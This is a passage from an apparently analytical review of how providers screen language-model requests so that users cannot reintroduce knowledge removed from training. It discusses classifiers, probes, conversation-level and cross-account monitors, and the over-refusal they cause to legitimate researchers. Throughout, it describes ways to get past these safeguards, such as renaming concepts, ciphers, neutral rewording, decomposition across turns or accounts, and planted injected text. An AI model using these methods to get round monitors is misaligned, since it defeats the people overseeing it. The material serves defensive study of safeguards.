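| The model's own knowledge | Dissemination | 14.5% |
| | Writing in a given style | 9.5% |
| | Writing on the topic | 7.1% |

The rate of harmful responses, averaged over the tasks, varied widely between models. It was 4% for Llama 3, 36% for GPT-5.2 and 39% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4 Turbo is much older than GPT-5.2 but had a lower rate, 22%, so newer models weren't reliably safer.

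Part of the pattern in the table arises because a faithful translation of a hateful text is also hateful, so the classifier flags it. But Chu and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that kept the task nearly constant. They asked models for posts about a fictional character, based either on a supplied text alone or on the text and the model's own knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was 32 percentage points higher with the text alone than with both. The researchers infer that models apply stricter safeguards to what they learned in training than to what a user supplies. If they are right, there is less reason to rely on a model's training to catch reintroduced knowledge.

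The most useful result came from adding a safety check to the instructions. The researchers gave six of the models 94 hateful texts to translate and told them to check first whether the material was safe. Human annotators judged the responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo had translated every text without the check, but with it the harmful share fell to 28%. For the other five models, it fell below 5%. The models nearly always refused texts they judged harmful and translated those they judged harmless. They could evidently recognise harmful texts, but often didn't unless told to check.

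I doubt that the numbers apply directly to removed scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small set of documents, and propensities such as toxicity, which need no special facts. They suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge. Chu and colleagues' texts mostly belong with propensities, and they are obviously offensive. A dangerous page from a virology journal looks like any other page in it, and the danger depends on details and on what the reader does with them.

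Whether a model should always refuse is also debatable. Chu and colleagues use professional translators as their standard, citing a code of ethics that requires translators to turn down material that could harm the public. But courts need threats translated, and historians need translations of propaganda. A model that refuses these requests fails its users much as a circuit-broken model fails the vaccine researcher. A safety check at least lets the model's response depend on the task as well as the text.

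A filtered model running such a check would also have to judge material on a subject it never learned. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that it could partly do this. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer general ones. The model trained with removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. They think this is easy for a filtered model because it only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. But they got poor results when they tried to separate neurology from infectious disease using the filtered models' internal representations. A filtered model could probably learn to recognise that a pasted paper belongs to the removed subject, but it might have little basis for telling a dangerous paper on that subject from a harmless one.

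## Screening by content

A provider can have a second program, one that still has the removed knowledge, make that judgement about each request before the filtered model answers. When a user reintroduces removed knowledge, the text of the request gives the second program more evidence than usual.

### What the text gives away

A user who wants to put removed knowledge back into a model has to include it in the prompt, so a screener can examine the hazardous material directly. The more thoroughly a developer has removed a subject, the more of it the user has to supply. By contrast, a request for a dangerous fact that the model still knows can be one short sentence, which a curious student might also write.

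A prompt's length is, by itself, weak evidence that it contains removed knowledge. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot. The average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average reply about 600. A few very long documents may account for much of the input average, but people clearly give chatbots a lot of text for ordinary reasons.

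Neutral wording gives a screener weaker evidence. The definition of a "morrick" never mentions tigers, so the screener has to infer that it describes one, and every feature in the definition also appears in harmless texts.

A screener that looks only at the text can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone who intends harm if both paste in the same passage and ask the same question. The provider must then answer both or refuse both. A better text classifier can only help the provider decide whether the material is dangerous enough to refuse everybody.

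### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. The "constitution" is a plain-English list of restricted and permitted subjects. For a classifier that screens for chemical weapons, the permitted subjects include school chemistry and the chemistry of baking.

A language model without safety training first writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless replies. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques, and then train the classifiers on the result. Including examples from the permitted list improved detection by over 40%, probably because they taught the classifiers where the boundary lies.

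One classifier checks the input. The other checks the reply while the model is writing it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful,

$$p(y = 1 \mid t_{1:T'}),$$

where $t_{1:T'}$ is the reply so far and $y = 1$ means harmful. It stops the reply once the estimate passes a threshold. The user keeps whatever has already appeared, and in one test this included harmful information in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts. To set the thresholds, the researchers looked for the combination that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms on ordinary requests below fixed limits.

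Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. Nobody submitted a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which is far too much for a real product.

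The researchers then built an improved version that screened only for chemical weapons content, in which classifiers made from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training data, compared with 14% for Sonnet alone, and used about 24% more computing. The 95% comes from automated tests, not from people trying to beat this version. Its rate of false refusals depended heavily on who was asking.

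| What the improved classifiers screened | Share they blocked |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more than the model refused by itself |
| Users' chemistry-related conversations | 3.4 percentage points more than the model refused by itself |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, the broad exam | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level exam | 26% |

The first figure is small partly because most conversations aren't about chemistry. The last figure is probably a better indication of what a research chemist would experience, although exam questions differ from a chemist's real requests. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers lacked the expertise to distinguish difficult but harmless chemistry from dangerous chemistry. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of detection.

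A later version did better on ordinary traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran it in the background on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 and found that it would have refused 0.05% of them. They compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but that comparison overstates the improvement, because they also measured a classifier system of the earlier type and got 0.073%. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, people found one serious weakness but no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The 0.05% rate covers all traffic, so it doesn't measure how often the system would refuse virologists.

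The definition of harm in the 2025 paper covers text that provides hazardous information as well as text that requests it. This suits reintroduction well, because a pasted passage could trigger the input classifier whatever the user asks about it. Limited evidence also suggests that checking the input is effective. On a sample of prompts from the attack programme, the input classifier cut the rate of successful attacks from about 14% to 2%, and the output classifier brought it down to 0.5%.

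Still, these tests measured whether attackers could get information out of a model. They didn't separate prompts that supply hazardous knowledge from prompts that ask for it, or compare a model that lacks the knowledge with one that has it. The grading wouldn't suit such a comparison either, because it gave points for each expected detail in a reply, so a reply that repeated the user's own passage could score well. A test of reintroduction would have to count only details that weren't in the prompt.

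The two main strategies in the most successful attack reports were neutral rewording and very long answers. Sharma and colleagues believe that both mostly exploited the grading, and that many of the high-scoring replies were much less useful than an unguarded model's. This is plausible when rewording has made a question vague, but it may not hold for supplied material, because the prompt already contains the details.

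The input classifier's instructions also require it to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, regardless of content. Renaming a concept is a very small example of this. But people often define new words in technical writing, as in the "florp" example, so a provider could hardly apply the rule to every definition.

### Screeners in place of unlearning

Some researchers use a content screener instead of unlearning. The model keeps all its knowledge, and the screener decides for each prompt whether the model may use it.

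Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, begin with a small classifier that estimates the probability $p_C(f \mid x)$ that a prompt $x$ concerns the subject to be forgotten. Before a language model does anything else with a prompt, it turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. If the probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, the system distorts the embeddings, and the model answers the distorted prompt:

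$$\hat y = \begin{cases} h(\text{Corrupt}(e; \sigma)) & \text{if } p_C(f \mid x) \ge \tau \\ h(e) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $e$ stands for the embeddings, $h$ for the model and $\sigma$ for the strength of the distortion. The researchers distort only the first number in each embedding. They choose $\sigma$ by trying slightly stronger and slightly weaker distortions and moving towards whichever makes the model answer more like one that never learned the subject. On a multiple-choice test, such a model may answer at random.

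The method distorts flagged prompts instead of returning a fixed refusal, because a model that had never learned the subject would seldom refuse. This is bad for people whom the classifier flags by mistake. A vaccine researcher who gets a refusal at least knows that her request was blocked, but if her prompt is distorted, she may get a wrong answer with no warning.

Liu and colleagues also describe a more careful way to set the cutoff, called conformal prediction. The developer picks a tolerable error rate $\alpha$ and runs the classifier on $n$ prompts whose correct labels are known. Each prompt gets an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The cutoff is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil / n$ quantile of these scores. For a new prompt, the system keeps every label whose error score is at or below the cutoff, and it distorts the prompt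 if "forget" is among them, even if "retain" is too. On average, the system keeps the correct label for at least a share $1-\alpha$ of new prompts, provided that they come from the same source as the original $n$, which is usually not true of an attacker's prompts.

The researchers applied the method to facts about particular people, copyrighted text and the hazardous subjects in WMDP, using models with 0.5 to 236 billion parameters. For WMDP, they trained the classifier on synthetic questions and kept the real ones for the evaluation. They assume that an attacker's prompts resemble those the classifier was built for. A question attached to a pasted journal article doesn't look much like a WMDP question, so success on WMDP is poor evidence that the method works when the prompt supplies the knowledge. If the classifier did flag the article, the distortion would affect every token of it, and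 the model would probably struggle to read it, much as the circuit-broken models did.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGON*, replace the distortion with written instructions. Their system has a store $D_u$ of prompts that it should catch. A language model writes four paraphrases of each forbidden prompt, and the system keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. It doesn't store the answers. For hazardous knowledge, the detector gives each new prompt $x$ the score

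$$f(x, D_u) = \mathbb{I}(p_F(x) > \tau_1) + \max_{x_u \in D_u} \text{BERTScore}(x_u, x) + \text{ROUGE-L}(D_u, x).$$

The first term is 1 if a fine-tuned Llama model rates the prompt as harmful with enough confidence, and 0 otherwise. BERTScore measures how similar the prompt is in meaning to the stored prompts, and ROUGE-L measures how many words it shares with them in the same order. If the total exceeds a threshold, the system retrieves the relevant policy, and a second model writes step-by-step instructions for handling the request. The system puts the policy and instructions before the user's prompt. The main model then reasons from them and, ideally, declines.

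With this system, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 73.1% to 26.2% on the WMDP biology questions and kept its score of 68.0% on MMLU. Unlike a filtered model, it still has the biology knowledge in its weights and scores low because it is following an instruction not to use that knowledge.

The detector caught 98.9% of the WMDP biology prompts, 98.3% of the chemistry ones and 96.7% of the cybersecurity ones. The classifier from Liu and colleagues' method caught between 78% and 84%. But every prompt in this comparison was about a forbidden subject, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The unchanged MMLU score suggests that false alarms on exam questions were rare, but it doesn't show whether the detector would wrongly flag an article that a student pastes in.

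Wang and colleagues' main experiments use benchmark questions without supplied passages. A long article shares few words with a short stored question, even one on the same subject, so the last term of the score probably wouldn't help much. The fine-tuned Llama model would have to detect the article, unless the developer compared each piece of the article with the store separately.

### Where the removed knowledge goes

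A screener needs some knowledge of the material it screens for. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. A developer could remove every picture of him from an image generator's training data, but a filter that blocks pictures of him has to have learned what he looks like, most likely from similar pictures. The system around the model therefore still contains the information that was removed from the model. Their example concerns copyright, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to hazardous science.

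How much a screener needs to have learned depends on its task. A list of terms may be enough to detect that a page is about virology. To tell a dangerous page from a harmless one on a similar topic, the screener has to represent roughly what each page would enable a reader to do. A screener that can't make that distinction may block harmless material, as Anthropic's classifiers seem to have done when they blocked 26% of graduate chemistry questions.

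For a hosted model, moving the knowledge into a screener is still worthwhile, because users can question the main model at length but see only the screener's decision. A refusal does leak a little information, since users can infer that the provider considers the passage dangerous. Open-weight models are a harder case, because if the developer publishes a screener with the model, anyone willing to fine-tune the screener may be able to recover the removed knowledge.

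The developer also needs examples to train the classifiers on. In Anthropic's method, a language model without safety training writes the harmful text for this. A model that never learned the subject would presumably write it badly. A company that filters its main model's training data might therefore have to train a second model on the unfiltered data and protect that model from theft.

A screener built from the filtered model would lack the same knowledge, so it would be least reliable on the subject that the developer most wants it to catch, though it would cost less to build. Barez and colleagues warn in general terms that unlearning can interfere with other safety measures, and this screener would be a clear example.

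### Small screeners and large models

Providers usually make the screener smaller than the model it guards, because it has to process every request. Liu and colleagues used classifiers as small as RoBERTa, an older language model, to guard models with up to 236 billion parameters.

A small screener may miss removed knowledge in a prompt that a large model can still use. For example, if someone's notes describe a morrick in several scattered remarks, a large model may put them together where a small one fails. Since larger models also make better use of what is in a prompt, reintroduction is likely to help users most in the cases where the screener is furthest behind the model. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that detection improved steadily with size.

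But recognising a subject is easier than answering questions about it, and specialised training makes up for some of the difference in size. The fine-tuned Haiku classifiers resisted jailbreaks better than the larger Sonnet, which was only prompted to act as a classifier, even when its prompt included 32 worked examples.

Cunningham and colleagues get around the size problem by reusing the guarded model's own work. As the model processes a conversation, their first-stage screener takes its internal numbers $\psi_t$ at each token $t$ and computes

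$$p_t = \text{sigmoid}(W^\top \psi_t + b),$$

a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. This is called a linear probe. For a model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, a probe did almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. In the full system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to such a classifier for a second look.

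A probe can only use distinctions that the guarded model already makes, so it may work poorly on a model with removed knowledge. Rathi and Radford had difficulty separating neurology from infectious disease using filtered models' representations, which suggests this problem. In a model treated with RMU, a probe might easily detect the subject, because RMU pushes all text on it towards the same direction, but would have trouble telling one page on the subject from another for the same reason. Nobody seems to have tested either combination. Until someone does, a separate screener, trained on the subject and large enough to follow what users supply, is probably the safer design for a filtered model.

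### Whether any filter can judge meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give two arguments in *LLM Censorship* that even a very capable screener can't always decide whether a text has a forbidden meaning. The two arguments rest on different assumptions.

The first is about computer programs, which language models both read and write. A provider may want to block programs that behave in some forbidden way. Let $\mathbb{P}$ be the set of permitted behaviours, and assume that some programs behave in a permitted way and others don't. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, implies that no algorithm, given the text of an arbitrary program $M$, can always decide correctly whether its behaviour $L(M)$ is in $\mathbb{P}$. A filter that judges every possible program by its behaviour will therefore sometimes fail.

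The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't strictly apply to real prompts and computers, which are finite, but they argue that it is still hard in practice to establish what a program does, as the makers of antivirus software have found. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to a description of a tiger or a page from a journal, since neither is a program.

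Their other argument, about a filter that has access only to the model's replies, does work for texts of limited length. If a user and a model share a code, a coded reply gives the user the same information as a plain one, so Glukhov and colleagues require the filter to treat the two alike. Suppose that in a treasure hunt the filter must block "The vase is under the stairs" but may allow "The weather is fine". Some code turns the first sentence into the second. Without the code, the filter can't distinguish a harmless remark about the weather from one that reveals where the vase is, so it must block both. The same applies to any other harmless sentence, so a filter that meets the requirement must permit everything or block everything.

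This proof assumes that the model can apply whatever code the user describes, that the user can reverse it, and that the filter has no access to the code. Real models don't fully meet the first assumption. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguised text, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They caution that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

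The third assumption matters more for reintroduction. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their result about replies doesn't cover a filter that sees the input and output together. A user who calls a tiger a morrick has to define the word in the prompt, so a screener that reads the prompt has the definition too. The screener may not be capable enough to recognize that the definition describes a tiger, but doing so is logically possible.

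A proof that no filter is always right does not show how often a particular filter is wrong. Glukhov and colleagues accept that detection can make attacks harder. They want providers to treat this as a security problem, where imperfect defences are normal, and to add measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how an imperfect filter can still help. Imagine a task with $N$ steps, all of which must succeed. With fully detailed advice, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and with half the detail, 50% of the time. Suppose that an attacker gets full detail past the filter for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest. The chance of success per step is then

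$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

The filter lowers the chance of finishing a 50-step task from $0.95^{50}$, about 8%, to $0.77^{50}$, about 0.0002%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, and the researchers admit that a real user could often recover from a bad answer by asking again. The filter's effect also depends on how much help the user needs. For a single step, it lowers the chance only from 95% to 77%. Someone who pastes in a nearly complete account and lacks one detail, like the user Bogen and colleagues describe, is much closer to the single-step case.

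## Screening by conversational context

A user can also give the model material a little at a time, so that each message contains less for a content classifier to detect. To judge such a request, a screener needs the conversational context, which includes earlier turns, attached documents, results from tools such as web search, and earlier sessions if the provider keeps them.

Conversational context is better evidence of what a user wants the model to do than of the user's situation in the real world. If a user writes that she develops vaccines, the conversation contains her claim but nothing that confirms it. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that safety systems which infer a user's circumstances from the chat rely entirely on text that the user could have made up.

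### Four messages about a morrick

Suppose that a developer has removed tigers from a model, and a user reintroduces them over four messages.

| What the user does | What the message shows by itself | What it shows with the earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which features all cats share | A question about cats | A question about cats |
| Describes the "morrick", a big, striped animal in a game | An invented animal, perhaps based on a zebra | An invented animal, perhaps based on a zebra |
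| Adds that a morrick is a kind of cat | An invented cat of unknown size and colour | A description of a tiger |
| Asks how a morrick differs from a zebra | A question about an unknown word | A question about tigers |

A screener that checks each message separately would probably pass all four messages, but one that reads the whole conversation could recognise the tiger at the third message, before the user asks anything about it.

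The model also needs the earlier messages to answer the fourth, so within a single conversation the provider can always give the screener everything the model receives.

A user can also split a task into requests that are each useful alone and combine the answers elsewhere, which researchers call a decomposition attack. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, describe people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and had a model draft their cover letters and answer interview questions. Honest applicants send the same requests. The user can also spread the requests across separate conversations, so the screener may not see them all.

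Most research on context concerns decomposition or jailbreaks spread over several turns, so its results apply to reintroduction only by inference. They do show that a single message is often not enough to judge by. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites a result in which human testers spread their attacks over several turns and succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The same defences had stopped over 90% of single-message attacks.

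### Reading the reply next to the prompt

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers checked the prompt and the reply separately, and Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in this approach. The input classifier could miss a harmful request that was split into fragments and scattered through a long harmless text. The output classifier could miss a harmful reply that used substitute terms, because it checked the reply without the prompt that explained them.

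Their 2026 system uses an exchange classifier instead. It checks the prompt, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the full conversation as context. Fragments that the classifier misses in the prompt often become detectable when the model starts to reassemble them. Checking the reply should also help if a model rebuilds removed knowledge from harmless facts, since the knowledge then appears only in the reply.

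To compare the designs, the team counted attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. People found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate. With counts this small, the difference could easily be chance, and the two systems guarded different models. But the most serious attacks, which worked on all eight questions, were also harder to find in the new system. People found four against the older system, after 27 hours of work on average, and one against the new system, after 100 hours.

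The exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic, about half the older system's rate, so the extra context didn't lead to more refusals for ordinary users. However, it cost 50% more to run. The team then added a smaller classifier that screened all traffic first and passed about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. They also updated the models and software. Together these changes cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Replacing the smaller classifier with a linear probe reduced the cost to 3.5% of the older system's.

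Training a probe to judge a conversation as it unfolds raises a problem. The training label covers the whole exchange, but the first two messages about the morrick could equally begin a harmless conversation about zebras. Ordinary training would push the probe towards an uncertain score for any opening that harmful and harmless conversations share. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the training error at each token $t$ by

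$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so it can rate the opening as harmless and change its estimate later without a penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight. In use, the probe keeps a running average that counts recent tokens most.

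### Keeping a risk estimate across turns

Other systems update their estimate once per turn. *THRD* (2026) introduces one that needs no extra training. A language model assesses whether the conversation is heading towards harm, based on features such as role-play, increasingly sensitive topics, and earlier turns that look like steps towards a harmful goal. A second check evaluates each reply after the user has received it, and the result counts towards the next turn's assessment.

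Checking afterwards is meant for gradual attacks, in which a single reply seldom does much harm but may show where the conversation is going. It suits reintroduction poorly, because a user who pastes in a passage and then asks for the one missing detail may need only one reply. TurnGate, a system described in *Cognitive Firewall*, suits this case better because it reads the history together with the model's proposed reply and blocks the first turn that would enable harm.

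How a system combines its evidence also matters. *Cognitive Firewall* criticises designs that reduce a conversation to a single number, and cites an analysis showing that an average of per-turn risks is not enough. In the morrick conversation, if each message gets a low score by itself, both the average and the maximum are low. A sum would grow, but it would also grow in any long, harmless conversation. The screener has to read the messages together to find a meaning that no single message has.

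*Cognitive Firewall* checks the user's apparent intent, the context the user claims, and the consistency of the conversation before the model answers. A fourth check covers the reply. Any one of the four can block, so a reassuring result on one check can't cancel a worrying result on another. However, each additional check is another chance to stop a legitimate user.

### Looking back over a user's history

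Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested whether a provider could use a user's earlier requests to detect a task that had been split into parts. They wrote 50 hard biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a small 7-billion-parameter model split each question into ordinary-looking parts and combined GPT-5's answers, the figure rose to 45.3%. Training the small model to split questions better raised it to 50.6%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses.

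The researchers then measured how well classifiers could distinguish parts of these questions from parts of WMDP questions, which the same models answer freely. They used AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.60 on single prompts. Training it on examples of the attack raised its AUC to 0.76.

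To use the history, they stored each user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30 from as many as 400, and had a model judge the user from those. AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for the much larger Llama-3-70B. A history seems to help most when the screener is capable enough to connect the prompts in it.

Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the most recent ones, because ordinary requests soon push older evidence out of a fixed window. Even so, every classifier tested produced many more false positives when a large share of a user's history was harmless. If a user pasted in a passage last week, a store of the most suspicious prompts would probably keep it and help the screener interpret today's question. The store would be less likely to keep the remark that a morrick is a kind of cat, because it ranks each prompt by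 how suspicious it looks on its own.

Giving the screener the complete history doesn't solve this either. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested a model that read every message from all sessions in order. In one set of scenarios, the parts of an attack were scattered among unrelated traffic. In a harder set, a program had also reworded them to look innocent within any one session. The model caught only about half as many attacks in the harder set, although the full record was well within its input limit. A system that kept just the 50 most informative fragments did better on both sets. Each set had only 54 scenarios, and all the screeners used models from one company, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact size of the drop.

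### When the requests come from different accounts

A per-user history helps only if the provider knows which requests belong to the same user. In 2025, Anthropic reported a hacking campaign whose operators split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) try to combine such evidence while the requests are still arriving.

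In their system, an ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system also turns the request into a vector $e_t$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares this with the centres $c_j$ of existing groups of requests from all accounts. It picks the closest group,

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \langle e_t, c_j \rangle,$$

or starts a new one if none is close enough. When a request looks suspicious by itself, or a group has collected several moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse the new request. About 99% of requests have almost no added delay.

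The researchers hid divided cyberattacks in simulated traffic. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, the new system caught between 81% and 87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. At a hundred to one, the new system caught 65.8% and the standard monitor 55%, both with false positives in about 1.5% of harmless conversations. Real traffic probably contains an even smaller share of attacks. A provider would also struggle to justify a refusal in one or two of every hundred harmless conversations.

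Six people then attacked the system for two months and found that changing the vocabulary of related requests could scatter them among neighbouring groups. The researchers responded by comparing each request with several groups at once. A definition of "morrick" and a question about tigers could also fall into different groups because their vocabulary differs.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, report far fewer false positives with a system that ignores accounts. They trained a small model to give similar vectors to fragments of the same harmful task, even when the fragments concern different subjects. A second, untrained model checks whether a new request nearly repeats an earlier one. If it does, it gets the same decision as the earlier request, which keeps the system from treating common harmless questions as parts of an attack. Otherwise, the system blocks the request if its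 vector from the first model is close enough to that of any stored request.

TwinGate caught at least one fragment of about 77% of harmful tasks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. It handled over 1,700 requests per second on four graphics processors. Attackers usually got one or two answers before it stopped them, because the first fragment has no earlier fragment to match. A user who pastes in a passage and asks about it in the same message may never send a second fragment to catch.

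Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, although the same researcher led both teams. They imagine three accounts that each ask for one part of a task. The accounts could belong to one person who combines the answers, or to three strangers who each need one part for ordinary work. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, any screener that relies on them has to treat the cases alike.

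A test of ten screeners used 91 computing tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality that the attacks needed. A screener could block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten stopped the attacks while staying within these limits. On kinds of task that were new to the screeners, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

The choice of harmless requests probably explains much of the difference from the TwinGate results. The TwinGate team took theirs from general collections of instructions, and most had little to do with the attacks. The later team used requests from people who, like the vaccine researcher, ask for exactly what an attacker asks for. In their theory, screening has an advantage only when those people have long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones, but this advantage disappears if attackers can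 try repeatedly and learn from the refusals. The researchers conclude that a provider needs further evidence or control, such as reliable links between accounts.

Splitting a conversation between accounts is less useful for reintroduction. If the fourth message about the morrick comes from a new account, the model has no definition of the word and can't answer. The user has to either repeat the definition, which gives the screener another chance to read it, or combine the separate answers without the model's help, which is often the work the user wanted the model to do. The biology experiment with GPT-5 shows that a weaker model can sometimes combine the answers instead, so this difficulty protects the provider only partly.

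### Search results and saved files

Removed knowledge can also enter a conversation without the user typing it. For example, a student might ask for a summary of recent work on vaccines, and the search tool might return a paper on a subject that the developer removed from the model. The model can use the paper, though the student may never open it. A screener that checks only what users write would miss the paper.

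The provider could screen search results on their own before the model reads them, and leave out a hazardous document without refusing the student's request. But search tools often return short extracts, which can be as hard to judge on their own as the messages about the morrick. The screener should also check the extracts together with the question and the reply. If it finds hazardous content, that is weaker evidence about the user than a pasted passage, because the search tool chose the document.

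Material can also persist between sessions. Azarafrooz lists places where it can collect, including a model's long-term memory, shared files and database entries, and notes that these often don't record where their contents came from. In one example, a model summarises a confidential setting in neutral prose for a weekly digest, and a later session sends the digest outside the company. Similarly, a model might summarise a hazardous paper in a user's notes and read the notes a month later, when nothing marks them as coming from that paper. A provider could reduce this problem by labelling saved text with its source. *Magnet* (2026) observes that persistent storage is an easy place to check for misuse, but adds to the risk if someone compromises it.

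Removing a document after the model has read it may not be enough. *CausalArmor* (2026) deals with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. It warns that the model's earlier reasoning can stay in the conversation and bring back the unwanted behaviour after the original text is gone. Removed knowledge could return in the same way if the model has already explained the document in its notes, so a provider would have to delete the explanation too.

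### The privacy cost of histories

All the screeners that look beyond one conversation require the provider to keep records, nearly all of them from people who have done nothing wrong. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Grouping requests by meaning doesn't require names, but the provider still has to store what people wrote or something derived from it.

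Sun, Li and colleagues accept that keeping this material indefinitely would conflict with privacy principles. Keeping it for less time protects privacy better but catches fewer attackers who wait between requests. TwinGate stores requests as vectors, and one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory can hold about 6 million of them. At 1,000 requests per second, the rate in the researchers' storage test, that memory would fill in 100 minutes. If the system then deleted the oldest entries, an attacker could wait until the earlier fragments were gone, so the researchers merge similar old entries instead. Detection remained good when the store was a quarter of the size of all the traffic, but fell noticeably at 15%.

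Another drawback of comparing accounts is that one person's requests can affect how the provider treats someone else. In Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' system, a language model reads suspicious prompts from other accounts before deciding on a new request. Ten virologists at different universities might all paste in the same new paper the week it appears, and this kind of screener could mistake them for one person using ten accounts.

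## Screening by inferred intent

The ten virologists and a person with ten accounts would want the answers for different purposes. A screener can try to estimate a user's purpose from what the user has written, and this estimate is called inferred intent. No outside source confirms it, so it can be wrong even if the screener understands the whole conversation.

Inferred intent is separate from the topic of a request, the severity of the harm that could follow, and the purpose the user states. People ask about a topic such as virology for many reasons. Severity can be low even when the intent is plainly bad. In the dataset from *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026), annotators marked a request for an insult about someone's hairy back as "completely harmful", though it would do little harm. An engineer who asks how a dam might fail has a harmless purpose, but someone else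 could use the answer to do great damage. The stated purpose is only one piece of evidence of intent, and a screener can reject it.

"Intent" can mean a user's immediate aim (the output they want now) or their further purpose (what they plan to do with it). A request for a summary makes the immediate aim obvious but may give no sign of the further purpose. Users who reintroduce removed knowledge can ask for something as ordinary as a summary, so the screener has to estimate their further purpose.

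### Three people with the same passage

Suppose three people paste the same passage from a virology journal into a language model. A student asks for a summary, and a safety officer asks for a list of the risks it describes. The third person is planning harm and sends an exact copy of the student's message.

| | Student | Safety officer | Person planning harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Virology | Virology | Virology |
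| Request | A summary | A list of risks | A summary |
| Stated purpose | Coursework | A laboratory safety review | Coursework |
| Reasonable inference | Studying | Preventing accidents | Studying |
| Real purpose | Studying | Preventing accidents | Causing harm |

A screener that estimates intent could recognise that a safety officer asks about dangers in order to reduce them, even if a list of risks looks more alarming than a summary. But if someone planning harm copies a student's message, the screener can't tell the two messages apart, so it will reasonably but wrongly infer that both senders have the student's intent.

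A screener can also confuse the user's purpose with that of whoever wrote the passage. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tests for this by asking models to describe images that contain hazardous written instructions. It counts a refusal as a mistake because describing an image is a harmless task. Since repeating the instructions could spread them, its ideal reply describes the image but leaves them out. Leaving out the hazardous text may be impossible with a pasted journal page, because that text is what the student wants summarised.

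### Estimates that models already make

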